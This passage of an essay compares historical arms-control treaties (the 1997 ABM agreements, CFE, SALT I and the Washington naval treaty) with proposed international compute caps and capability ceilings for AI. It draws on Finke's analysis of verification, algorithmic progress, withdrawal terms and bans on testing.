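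Opponents in Congress thought the 1997 agreements restricted too much. They expected the government to weaken its own designs to avoid arguments with Russia, and many wanted to abandon the ABM Treaty. They forced President Clinton to promise that the Senate would vote on the agreements. Clinton waited for Russia's parliament to approve START II, a treaty reducing long-range nuclear weapons. It did so in April 2000, but he never submitted the agreements, which had little chance of winning the required two-thirds majority. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. Finke quotes President Bush's explanation that the treaty hindered protection against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles.

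The line failed partly because of its technical flaws and partly because the agreement that contained it had lost support. But because missile-defence capability increases gradually, both sets of critics had something to attack. Russian supporters of a strict treaty could say that any line allowed some dangerous defences, and American supporters of missile defence could say that it blocked some useful ones. Disputes over an AI capability ceiling would probably take the same form.

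### Surprise attack in Europe

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) was meant to prevent either alliance from being able to launch a surprise attack or a large-scale offensive. NATO and the Soviet-led group could each have 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. The Soviet-led group initially had many more tanks, so it had to make much larger cuts to meet the equal limits.

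Equal totals wouldn't have been enough, because an attacker could still concentrate its tanks. Suppose each side spreads 20,000 tanks evenly over ten sectors of the front. If one side secretly moves 4,000 of its tanks into a single sector from the others, it has 6,000 there against 2,000, an advantage of 3 to 1. The treaty therefore also limited how much equipment each side could keep in particular zones. Compute is easier to concentrate than tanks, because a state can switch its chips from running office software to analysing sonar data without moving them, and equal quotas would not prevent this.

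The Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals before the limits took effect, and then both it and its alliance dissolved. The Congressional Research Service notes that eight successor states divided the Soviet allowance in 1992. The parties later revised the zone limits at Russia's request. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023. Countries had removed a great deal of equipment under the treaty by then, but its limits were designed for two blocs that no longer existed.

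### How compute compares

Each treaty limited something that inspectors or satellites could count. Battleships were too big to hide, though Finke says several parties to the naval treaty broke its spirit or its terms. Missile silos couldn't move, so SALT I needed no inspectors on the ground. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't count the chips inside it, and smugglers can carry chips across a border. A compute quota would therefore need more intrusive verification than SALT I did.

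The negotiators also counted only part of what they feared. SALT I counted a missile with ten warheads as one launcher, just as a FLOP limit counts an operation the same whether the algorithm is good or bad. The treaty didn't settle how large the missiles could be either. The two sides agreed to enlarge their silos by no more than 10–15%, but if that limit applied to both depth and diameter, a silo's volume could grow by 52%. They never agreed on what made a missile "heavy", so the United States could only announce its own definition.

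Weapons technology changed slowly enough for these gaps to be tolerable for a time. The battleship *Mutsu*, which Japan had fought to keep at the Washington conference, was still in the fleet 20 years later. The largest Soviet missiles went from one warhead to ten in about 12 years, an increase of 21% a year. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they provide a tenfold gain in 2.1 years. At that rate, a fixed compute cap would allow 243 times as much effective compute after five years, the length of SALT I, and nearly five million times as much after 14 years, the length of the naval treaty. A cap proposed at the start of talks as long as those over the 1997 agreements would be about 65 times too weak by the end.

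Slow construction also made it safer to let states leave. A battleship took about three years to build, so the naval treaty's two-year notice period gave rivals time to respond. Parties to a compute treaty, though, would already have the chips, so a state could start a larger training run on the day it left. Finke considers the naval treaty a relative success, but would leave early withdrawal out of an AI treaty if no outside state could develop frontier AI.

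None of the governments could directly test what level of arms would be decisive. The American and Japanese navies rehearsed a Pacific war in war games, but the great battleship engagement they had planned for never took place. Carriers, submarines and American factories decided the real war. Nobody could test whether a president would retaliate after losing most of the country's missiles. Missile defence was a partial exception, because engineers could fire one interceptor at one target, but they couldn't rehearse a defence against hundreds of missiles.

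The 1997 agreements banned the tests that would show a defence could stop a strategic missile, rather than trying to measure how good the defence was. A government is unlikely to stake its survival on a defence it has never tested, and radar can detect a missile test from far away. AI has no equivalent yet. Finke points out that nobody has specified capability levels in a way that would hold up against parties trying to get around them. A ban on testing dangerous capabilities would also be almost impossible to check, because a laboratory can test a model thousands of times on its own computers without anyone outside noticing. Such a ban would also be harmful, since inspectors need those tests to learn how close a model is to the ceiling.
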